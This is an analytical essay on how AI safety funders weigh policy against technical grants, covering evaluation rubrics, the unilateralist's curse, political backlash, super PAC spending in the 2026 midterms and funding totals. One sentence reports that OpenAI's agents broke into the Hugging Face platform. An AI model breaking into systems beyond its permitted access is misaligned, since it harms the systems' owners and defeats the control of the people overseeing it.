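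The comparison works better for homelessness than for lobbying, because a clean bed in a shelter is most of what the funder wants, while a meeting is valuable only if it leads to something else. The quality of meetings is also hard to score. Giving extra points for meetings with more senior people could reward a group for having rich supporters, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests.

Counting outputs can also undervalue the most useful work. LawAI's analysis of the moratorium would count as one document, even if it changed the result. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings would have earned many more points, whatever they achieved. Changes to bills are a better measure, because the funder can compare drafts. But Green-Lowe couldn't name the three offices that had accepted his group's changes, so a funder using his rubric would have had to take his word or give the group no points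 for them.

A rubric would still have helped with some of his complaints. If a funder had told him in 2023 that it valued political skill above policy ideas, he could have hired different people or turned the money down. With a rubric, a funder would also have to apply the same standards to a think tank as to a lobbying group, or explain why it didn't. These benefits come before the grant and don't depend on measuring impact accurately.

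Funders of technical work use rough measures too. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson reviews grants made through Manifund, which gives experts budgets to distribute. He considered a $143,200 technical grant a success because the researchers, who went on to found Timaeus, had shown that their approach was worth pursuing. They had published numerous papers, but he admitted that his understanding of them was shallow. For $37,000 in grants to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he cited its growth from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and its early coverage of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Neither set of results shows that AI became safer. But a funder who doubted Richardson's opinion of Timaeus could ask another expert to read the papers, while no expert could tell from a subscriber count whether the newsletter had influenced any officials.

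Rewarding groups for proving their influence also encourages them to claim credit, which can damage the relationships they depend on. After The Verge published its report on the moratorium, Blackburn's spokesperson contacted the outlet to dispute that Bannon had persuaded the senator. Bannon had a large audience and could annoy her without much risk, but a small policy group that boasted of changing her mind might never get another meeting.

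## Political backlash and the risk of doing harm

When a policy group loses an official's trust, the official may also stop meeting with other groups that have the same funder, or decide that AI safety is the other party's cause. Policy grants therefore carry downside risk, the chance that a grant leaves things worse than making no grant, and the damage can far exceed the size of the grant.

### Why a failed campaign can cost more than a failed study

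A policy campaign can do harm when it fails, while a failed research project usually wastes only the funder's money and a few people's time. Technical research can also do harm, for instance by speeding up AI, but often because it succeeded.

A company that had ignored a subject may hire lobbyists once someone drafts a bill about it, and the lobbyists stay after the bill fails. If only Democrats sponsor a group's bills, Republicans may start to oppose the idea without considering its merits. A campaign can also do harm by getting a weak law passed. Once companies organise their work around the law and legislators move on to other subjects, replacing it is harder than correcting a mistaken paper, which the next paper can do.

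Funders can easily overlook damage to other grantees because it doesn't appear in the budget of the grant that caused it. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a grant worth 40 units. If a scandal over that grant made twenty others of the same value 5% less effective, the loss would be 20 × 40 × 0.05 = 40 units, as much as the funder hoped to gain from the grant.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a campaign would do 10 units of harm, and five funders independently estimate its value as −25, −15, −10, −5 and +5. The average is correct and four of the five funders decline, but the fifth pays for the campaign, so it goes ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, and that person may be optimistic because of a mistake.

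The curse gets worse as the number of funders grows. If each has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful campaign for a good one, the chance that at least one of five will pay for it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The funders could protect themselves by taking a vote, or by letting any one of them veto a grant. But suppose they are just as likely to mistake a good campaign for a harmful one:

| Rule for five funders | Chance that a harmful campaign gets money | Chance that a good campaign gets none |
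|---|---|---|
| Any one can fund it | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| Any one can veto it | 0.03% | 67% |

Giving each person a veto creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because one person's mistaken objection can block a good project. Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that people in this position should give weight to the others' views, for example by going along with the majority.

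The example assumes that the funders make their mistakes independently, but AI safety has few large funders, and some of them ask the same people in Washington for advice. Shared advice makes it less likely that one of the five will go ahead with a harmful campaign, but more likely that all five will turn down a good one for the same bad reason.

### Fellows in Congress and subpoenas to critics

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a grantee, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics suspected that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. Some also thought that the licensing rules favoured by people in the funder's circle would benefit the largest AI companies.

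The grant clearly caused this backlash, since without it there would have been no fellows to write about. Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, had anticipated this problem. In weeatquince's 2022 thread, he called attempts to "get our guys into government" somewhat uncooperative and thought they also made the AI safety community's thinking worse. But it is hard to find lasting damage from the story. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, and Horizon continued to place its own.

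OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025 are a less clear case. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI demanded documents from several groups, including Encode, the advocacy group that received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring and was also campaigning for SB 53. Encode's general counsel accused OpenAI of intimidation.

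Encode's donors paid for the advocacy that probably drew the subpoena. But OpenAI could send subpoenas only because Musk had sued it, and it sent them to groups with quite different funders. Lawyers' fees and lost time are a real burden for a small organisation, and a grantmaker could budget for them. These burdens didn't stop SB 53, which became law that September.

### Who provoked the super PACs?

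A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The AI industry's largest, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its biggest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

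This is the kind of organised opponent that cautious funders feared. It launched the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, so the timing fits the theory that safety campaigners provoked it. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law.

However, the timing would be much the same if the industry had copied a method that worked. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, rewarding allies in both parties and punishing opponents. The crypto industry built Fairshake without any AI safety campaign to provoke it. AI companies also have their own reasons to resist regulation. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) points out that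 federal rules could hurt their profits by slowing the release of new models. Some version of Leading the Future would probably have appeared whatever AI safety funders did, though their grants may have influenced when it started and whom it attacked.

There is better evidence that the industry's spending provoked the other side. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, launched months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network, which has a super PAC for each party. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave it $500,000, said he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and was particularly motivated by Leading the Future. Another pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, formed in June 2026 for the same purpose.

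A foundation can't make grants for these groups' work as it can for a think tank's, because 501(c)(3) charities aren't allowed to support or oppose candidates. But voters and journalists who see AI safety money in an election may not distinguish these groups from ordinary philanthropy.

### Anthropic's $20 million and the undisclosed donors

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the network, on condition that the group not use the money to influence federal elections. Two months later, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* showed that other donors must have given at least $5.5 million. Public First Action had passed that much to super PACs, and none of it could have been Anthropic's. The public couldn't identify these other donors because a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name them.

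Anthropic's condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a gift that pays for an organisation's staff and polling lets the organisation spend more of its other donations on elections.

Transformer found Public First's secrecy ironic because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors, although it also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't. Cohen replied that Public First's arrangement seemed "pretty standard", and Transformer agreed that it wasn't unusual in Washington.

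Public First could have avoided this criticism by asking donors to give to the super PACs directly, as Cohen did. The secrecy also helped opponents. In October, The Stanford Review's hostile article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* described one of the network's super PACs as getting most of its money from a nonprofit that Anthropic primarily funds. Readers would naturally conclude that Anthropic was paying for the election ads. Public First could have corrected that impression by naming the donors who paid for them.

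### What the money bought in November 2026

The midterm elections were the first large test of both networks. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
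| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Other counts are lower. An independent tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, and Public First's won 59%. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher win rate shows little about what the money achieved. In the most expensive competitive general-election race it entered, its network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

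The industry came closest to a clear victory in June, when Bores lost a Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a $10 million campaign by a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because he could present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so the two networks may have spent $23 million on a choice between candidates who would vote much the same way on AI.

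Leading the Future also lost some support over its attack on Bores. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. This industry spending is the best-documented case of AI political money provoking organised opposition.

Public First can plausibly claim to have influenced some wins. It spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in a competitive district, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so Rutinel might have won without help. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and is now going to Congress. It spent another $960,000 to get a Republican through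 an Alabama primary, but he lost in November even though the district had been redrawn to favour his party.

### Whether AI safety became a partisan cause

Public First tried to avoid choosing a party, but it had more success with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Many Democrats campaigned against big tech companies, and some now see their victories as a mandate to regulate those companies (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote one senator promising a forest's worth of subpoenas). AI regulation could become a Democratic cause because its Republican supporters lost their seats.

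This is hard to blame on policy grants. Voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs, and they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. The split is also still limited. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor found that large majorities in both parties support immediate government action on AI. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him.

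There is less to say so far about the fear of entrenching a bad rule, because Congress hasn't passed a major law on AI safety. The nearest example is the federal draft of June 2026, which included a three-year freeze on state laws. A safety group that helped to pass it might have regretted doing so if the federal duties had proved weak. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and repealing a bad law would need 60 votes too.

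### Attacks through a shared funder

In February 2026, Fox News attacked Coefficient Giving for what a critic called "radical projects". The article was about roughly $130 million that Open Philanthropy had given for criminal justice reform, and it did not mention AI. The grants included $3.3 million to Color of Change and its affiliates. Color of Change later campaigned to defund the police. Coefficient replied that it had stopped making such grants in 2021, that it had also funded the American Conservative Union, and that Trump had signed one of the reforms enacted during those years.

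The attack drew on the old grants, and no decision about AI policy grants could have prevented it. It still matters to AI groups, because an official who reads the Fox News article may be warier of anyone with Coefficient's money. A policy grant can cause trouble for grantees in an unrelated field, even years after the programme that made it has closed. Giving to both sides offered limited protection. The American Conservative Union received $612,000, less than half a percent of the total, and the article mentioned this only towards the end.

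Technical groups can face this kind of backlash too. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR, which tests AI models, couldn't judge Anthropic fairly because METR's funding could be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation owns Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that his post drew nearly 5 million views, but didn't check whether his claim was right. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Coefficient's chief executive replied that the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient.

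Bass published this just after Anthropic's chief executive had proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. METR's measurements had been public for years, but they became worth attacking once they might affect how companies operate. A funder that wants research to influence anyone can't avoid political risk by paying only for research.

Bass also attacked the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, saying the same money paid for alarming coverage. The centre is offering newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). If readers believe donors bought the coverage, even accurate reporting will persuade fewer of them.

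AI safety is unusually exposed to attacks of this kind. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe an elite-led movement with a distinctive culture and close ties to a few major donors. Its critics can link almost any two organisations through a shared funder, as The Stanford Review did with METR and Encode. These events support the fear of harm to other grantees more than they support the other fears about backlash, although nobody has shown that METR or Encode lost influence as a result.

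The government could do more serious damage. In September 2026 two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate non-profits that oppose data centres, alleging that the groups were backed by money linked to China. One of the chairmen said that groups that broke the law should lose their tax-exempt status. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an account of the request in the partisan outlet RedState, names no AI safety funder. But a charity that does both research and advocacy would lose tax-deductible donations for both if an inquiry like this one went against it.

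### The cost of saying no

Sam Hilton's 2022 complaint about the Long-Term Future Fund started the argument over its high bar for policy work. He thought funders counted the risks of making policy grants but forgot the risks of refusing them. His example was COVID, when governments were briefly open to new ideas about preparing for disasters, but only groups that already existed could take advantage of that.

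AI had a similar moment in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. This time he arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came with urgent and very basic questions. If such interest lasts six months and a new policy group needs eighteen months to hire good people and earn officials' trust, a group whose funder waits for the interest before making its first grant will be ready a year after the interest has faded.

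Policy windows also make bad grants more harmful, since a clumsy group would have met the same six lawmakers. These windows can close quickly. Even after public concern about AI rose as much in one week as it had in the previous year, voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, by Shor's count.

Hilton also argued that money can make a project safer, particularly if the funder gives it for that purpose, such as to hire someone who is good at communications. In Open Philanthropy's riskier example, a 20% chance of doing harm lowered the value of a $1 million grant from 40 units to 20. If another $100,000 for lawyers and press staff halved that chance, the grant would be worth 30 units, or about 27 per million dollars, while rejecting it would produce nothing. The same approach might have helped Public First, which needed a better policy on naming donors more than another advertisement.

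Some new projects aim to reduce risk. Hilton knew of one that helped academics talk to policymakers, and he believed it had made those conversations less likely to go wrong. He also disagreed with funders about whom to trust. As he understood it, funders felt safest with people they knew well who had some twenty years' experience, while people in policy warned that senior figures bring political baggage and that junior staff attract less attention. But the Horizon fellows were mostly early in their careers, and Politico still wrote about them.

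Hilton's complaint that advisers' vetoes add up also fits the table of funding rules, which shows a veto stopping most good campaigns. A veto may be worth that loss for a campaign that could ruin the field's reputation in Congress. It makes little sense for a training course or a published report, where a mistake does less harm and is easier to correct.

The fear of provoking an opponent should also carry less weight than it did in 2022. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in 2028. Safety funders can no longer prevent its opposition by staying out of politics, and it is much easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one. If they withdraw, lawmakers who want advice will still hear from the industry's lobbyists.

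## Whether policy work has been underfunded

Funders who turn down too many good policy groups leave the field short of money. Nobody publishes a yearly total for AI policy grants that would show whether this has happened, so comparisons with technical research have to rely on accounts from individual funders and on staff counts.

### Money and staff

Philanthropists gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. The best figures for later years come from the largest funders. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, gives the organization's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in the post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects totals for other funders, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people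 work in the field.

| Year | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Survival and Flourishing Fund: all causes | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 300 | 100 |
| 2023 | – | $33 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | 600 | 500 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | $64 million | – | – |

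The available figures don't show policy funding separately. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), but that share includes both policy work and technical research. Coefficient's policy funding can't be found by subtracting its technical funding from its total, because the public list for its main AI fund, which includes policy grants, adds up to $324 million for 2025, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed to technical research.

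The closest available figure for total policy funding is Jason Green-Lowe's estimate that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance. If that is about right, the funder's technical, security and fieldbuilding grants in 2025 were up to 3.5 times as large. But a 2024 analysis, using a much narrower definition than Oehlsen's, put Open Philanthropy's technical grants at $28 million, less than a third of Green-Lowe's estimate for governance. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million, leaving about $9 million for all other technical research, including interpretability and alignment theory. It is therefore unclear whether Open Philanthropy gave less to policy than to technical work in 2024, and some of its technical grants paid for tests that policymakers wanted.

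By 2026, technical research was almost certainly receiving more funding than policy work. In July, Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research, partly by having AI systems help with the theory. The grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety and nearly equals the $168 million in the table for 2024. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the sum, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Policy grants would have had to grow roughly tenfold to keep up, and no funder has reported growth close to that.

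The staff figures look better for policy work. Technical staff outnumbered non-technical staff by three to one in 2022 and by only 1.2 to one in 2025. Some of this change comes from better counting. One version of the list has 489 non-technical staff, compared with 100 in 2022. Of the 489, 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Those organisations have grown, but the earlier count probably missed many of their people. Of the 195 staff at newer organisations, 85 work for the European AI Office or for the British and American governments' AI institutes, which don't depend on donors.

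That version classes 161 of the 489 people as working in research, 79 in advocacy and 223 in "governance", which covers think tanks, company teams and government offices. It leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and the Horizon Institute, so the true number of advocates is higher. It also counts 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, where one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

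### What the counts miss

Coefficient leaves some sensitive policy grants out of its public database, but some of the largest technical grants are missing too. In November 2026, the Resolution grant was still missing, as was more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The two funds that make most of Coefficient's AI grants listed $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient had committed in August. Comparing policy and technical grants using the database would therefore leave out a lot of both.

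Manifund also runs Trace, a database of about $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, sorted by cause. AI assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Some totals are also guesses, such as the estimated $47 million given by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool for urgent grants. Only 9% of that amount is itemised in Trace.

Funding for 501(c)(4) groups is even harder to trace, and these totals exclude the tens of millions that each side spent on the 2026 midterms. That money paid for political work, so the totals understate how well funded advocacy was.

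Leaving out companies and governments makes technical work look less well funded than it is. AI companies pay for safety research on their own models and sometimes for research by outsiders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. Companies and governments also employ policy staff, and removing these employers from the staff lists leaves the ratio of technical to non-technical staff almost unchanged, at about 1.2 to one. But the lists include only 40 people at Anthropic, all under interpretability, which is probably too few.

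Companies and governments are also unlikely to pay for some kinds of policy work. An AI company has commercial reasons to fund research that makes its models more reliable, but much less reason to fund a campaign for rules it opposes. Policy work could therefore receive less total funding than technical research even if philanthropists gave it more.

### When less money means too little

A field can receive less money than another and still have enough. Policy work is underfunded compared with technical research if the next dollar would do more good in policy.

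Suppose that each field has diminishing returns, so that doubling its money always adds the same amount of good. If *T* is the money for technical work and *P* the money for policy, the total benefit is:

*a* ln *T* + *b* ln *P*

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much more good technical work and policy work do when their funding grows by a given proportion. If *T* and *P* are their current funding, the next dollar is worth *a*/*T* in technical work and *b*/*P* in policy, so policy is underfunded if *b*/*a* is greater than *P*/*T*. With $350 million for technical work and $100 million for policy, *P*/*T* is about 0.29. A funder should therefore move some money to policy if they think doubling its funding would do half as much good as doubling technical funding, but move some to technical work if they think it would do a fifth as much.

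Funders disagree about *b*/*a* by much more than that. The donor who avoided Open Philanthropy's grantees in 2024 built a rough model to compare policy work with alignment research. It assumes that a donation to research matters only if total spending ends up close to the amount needed. The donor guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the field would spend about $1 billion, with wide uncertainty about both. Under those guesses, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was more than a thousand times as cost-effective. But research was more cost-effective if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

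The donor chose policy before building the model and said so. The model's result depends mostly on how hard alignment is, so two funders could agree about a lobbying group's skill and still disagree about whether lobbying is underfunded.

Some funders consider policy work underfunded. Longview Philanthropy (2025), for example, included US policy advocacy among the "underfunded priority areas" it supported that year. Longview has some interest in saying this because it advises donors who might pay for such work, but it also has to choose between policy and technical proposals every month.

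### Six explanations for the gap

If evaluation is what holds policy money back, the gap should be widest for advocacy and narrow for policy research, which yields papers that outsiders can read. Other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work is hard to evaluate | Advocacy gets little, policy research gets more, and obscure technical work also gets little | Partial |
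| Few people can do it well | Money grows only as people gain experience | Partial |
| The law restricts lobbying | The gap appears only in lobbying and elections | Partial |
| Donors prefer other work | Funders with similar information spend very differently | Good |
| Funders fear doing harm | Controversial grants get extra checks | Good |
| Technical work costs more | The gap is wider in dollars than in staff | Good |

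The first prediction about evaluation holds up. The incomplete list has about eight technical staff for every advocate, but only about 1.6 for every person in policy research and governance. Policy research can also win very large grants. Coefficient recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Muehlhauser, who has long run Coefficient's governance grants, was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, does include advocacy, such as a grant to Good Ancestors Policy for work on global catastrophic risks.

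The Resolution grant doesn't fit so well. Alignment theory is among the hardest technical work to judge, since it has no agreed test of success. Yet Coefficient confirmed the grant, its largest for AI safety, six weeks after the first conversation. It also took only 12 days to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution argues that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments aimed only at a higher score, and a proof is easier to check than a lobbying claim. But neither organisation had much of a record to inspect. Coefficient must have relied heavily on its opinion of the founders, and it could do the same for a policy group.

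Timing is another problem for this explanation. Of the 79 advocates on the list, 46 work for groups or programmes that started in 2023 or later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears on the technical list until 2024 and as an advocacy group from then on. In 2023, politicians became interested in AI and funders such as Muehlhauser could now name laws they wanted, but lobbying didn't become any easier to evaluate.

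A shortage of people, which Muehlhauser described in 2021, probably explains more of the early gap than the recent one. Non-technical staff have grown by about 30% a year over the long run, compared with 21% for technical staff. Oehlsen says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, so the shortage isn't limited to policy. It also can't explain why the Center for AI Policy, which had staff it wanted to keep, ran out of money. But its funders doubted that it had the right people, so there may still be a shortage of skilled lobbyists.

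Senior staff who can run policy grants have also been scarce. Coefficient Giving has now split the work between a US team that Caleb Watney is building and Muehlhauser's team, which focuses on governance and other countries. If a lack of grantmakers was the constraint, US policy grants should rise noticeably over the next year or two, even though their results will be no easier to measure.

The law allows foundations to pay for policy research and for training officials, so it explains less than it seems to. It also isn't why the Long-Term Future Fund has been reluctant to support work with British policymakers.

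Donors' preferences affect which work gets funded. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, wants speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, most of which governments would have to adopt. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, supports governance and international cooperation, mainly in Europe and Asia. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences gives its AI safety money mostly to academic science. These funders can read much the same public evidence, so that evidence alone can't explain why they spend so differently.

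Good Ventures' preferences are less clear. When Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, tried to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's team would fund, a commenter noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures and suspected that the foundation was closed to right-of-centre policy work. His omission is weak evidence, but such a restriction would matter a great deal in a Congress where Republicans hold many of the votes. Other donors could fund that work instead. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, out of more than $1 billion across all causes.

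Fear of doing harm affected the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The company that runs the fund's rounds asked nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm people were still debating, a substantial number next to the 115 grants the fund eventually recommended. The panel had no veto, but the company's chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delay, and that some grants the evaluators had recommended didn't go ahead. The company also said it didn't want to recommend money for work likely to inflame public debate about AI, a test that a campaign is much more likely to fail than a mathematics paper.

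Technical work could receive much more money than policy work without any bias, because it costs more per person. Suppose that 600 technical staff cost $500,000 each, including computing power, and 500 policy staff cost $200,000 each. Technical work would then get three times as much money with only 1.2 times as many people. These costs are invented, but real grants also suggest that technical work is expensive. Redwood's new grant comes to more than $35 million a year. The staff list has ten people at Redwood, and even with 40, the grant would provide almost $900,000 a year per person. Resolution says it pays well above normal salaries for charities and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. FAR.AI, another technical group, raised more than $30 million in 2025 for research and fieldbuilding, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*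 (2026).

However, high costs alone don't justify a larger share of the money, because the price of research drops out of the formula above. If computing power doubled in price, each dollar would buy less research, but the research would also be scarcer and so more valuable at the margin. Costs do matter if research is useless below a certain scale. Resolution makes roughly this argument when it says it needs a critical mass of researchers and plenty of computing power to keep pace with AI companies.

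These explanations overlap, since a funder that can't evaluate a lobbying group will also find it hard to rule out harm. But difficulty of evaluation can't be the only explanation, because alignment theory is also hard to evaluate and isn't poorly funded, and advocacy still grew after 2023.

### The case for caution

When funders didn't know which laws would help, they had good reason to wait. Suppose a law would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, with even chances, and two years of research would show which. Backing the law now is worth nothing on average. A funder that waits for the research can avoid backing a harmful law, so waiting is worth 50 units on average, or 35 if the delay reduces the benefit by 30%.

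Acting now is better than waiting if the law is more than about 77% likely to help. If *p* is the probability that it would help, acting now is worth 100(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 70*p*. Muehlhauser's uncertainty in 2021 would put most laws well below that threshold, and some of the dozen ideas he listed in 2023 may have stayed below it.

The best reply is that a funder can build advocacy groups before choosing which law they will promote. Much of what a group needs, including staff who know how Congress works and officials who trust them, is useful whichever law it ends up supporting. The example also assumes that the research gets done. Funders could learn some of what they wanted to know, such as which proposals legislators would take seriously, only by having someone promote those proposals.

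The other argument for caution is that a bad law is hard to undo, while a funder that regrets not making a grant can often make it the following year. But a missed opportunity can be permanent too. If Congress passes a weak law while safety groups are still hiring, the funder can't go back and support a better one. A good law would also be hard to repeal, so the difficulty of repeal increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit of a policy grant.

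### The case that caution was costly

Oehlsen gives one of the better arguments against waiting, though she is writing about AI safety and biosecurity in general. She thinks money organisations get today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This applies at least as much to policy groups, because lobbyists need time to earn a senator's trust, whereas a laboratory can buy more computing power within weeks.

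If Oehlsen is right, caution did the most harm just before politicians became interested in AI. A group that started in 2021 would have had two years to prepare for the sudden attention in 2023, even if it had spent most of that time on issues that came to nothing. Coefficient funded research, training and fellowships in those years, which helped, but it was more cautious about groups that would have used that training to push for specific laws.

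A defender of caution could reply that the groups of 2021 might have prepared for the wrong debate. For example, a group built around Muehlhauser's initial, mild support for chip subsidies could have used its new influence on something its funder came to regret.

AI companies and their investors also have far more money than safety charities. Leading the Future alone raised more than three times as much in 2025 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes. Small additions to the safety side might therefore be especially valuable, because they pay for its first serious lobbyists rather than adding to an already large team.

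The best argument against the claim that policy work has been underfunded comes from research on lobbying, which found that the side with more money didn't reliably win. Safety groups and their allies defeated the moratorium on state AI laws without matching the industry's budget, which suggests that money wasn't their main constraint in that fight. But the coalition needed paid staff to organise it, and LawAI needed lawyers who could analyse a new text overnight. An extra $1 million may help a coalition a great deal if it lacks such people, but do little if it already has them.

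Funders' caution about campaigns on particular bills in 2021 therefore looks easier to defend than their caution about training and permanent organisations since 2023. In 2021, few people could name a good bill. After California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, it was clear that legislators would vote on AI safety whether or not safety groups were ready.

### New money from AI company listings

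Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). In the September interview where he gave this figure, he compared it to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The estimate covers giving to every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. Staff and early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell shares, so a listing late in 2026 would add little to that year's giving.

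Oehlsen is more guarded and says it is unclear how much money will arrive or when. The growth so far has come mainly from established funders. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence hadn't yet produced many large new donors.

Even 1% of Berger's $40 billion would give AI policy $400 million a year, about four times Green-Lowe's estimate of Open Philanthropy's governance grants. The shortage of people who can run policy groups or judge their proposals would then be a much bigger constraint than money. New donors without political advisers might favour technical research because they understand it, or give large sums to whichever policy group presents itself best.

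The OpenAI Foundation's giving may be an early sign of where the new money will go. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Its AI programme covers biological and cyber threats, model safety, and effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of these grants or given AI safety groups a way to apply. It would also have an obvious conflict of interest if it funded a campaign to regulate OpenAI.

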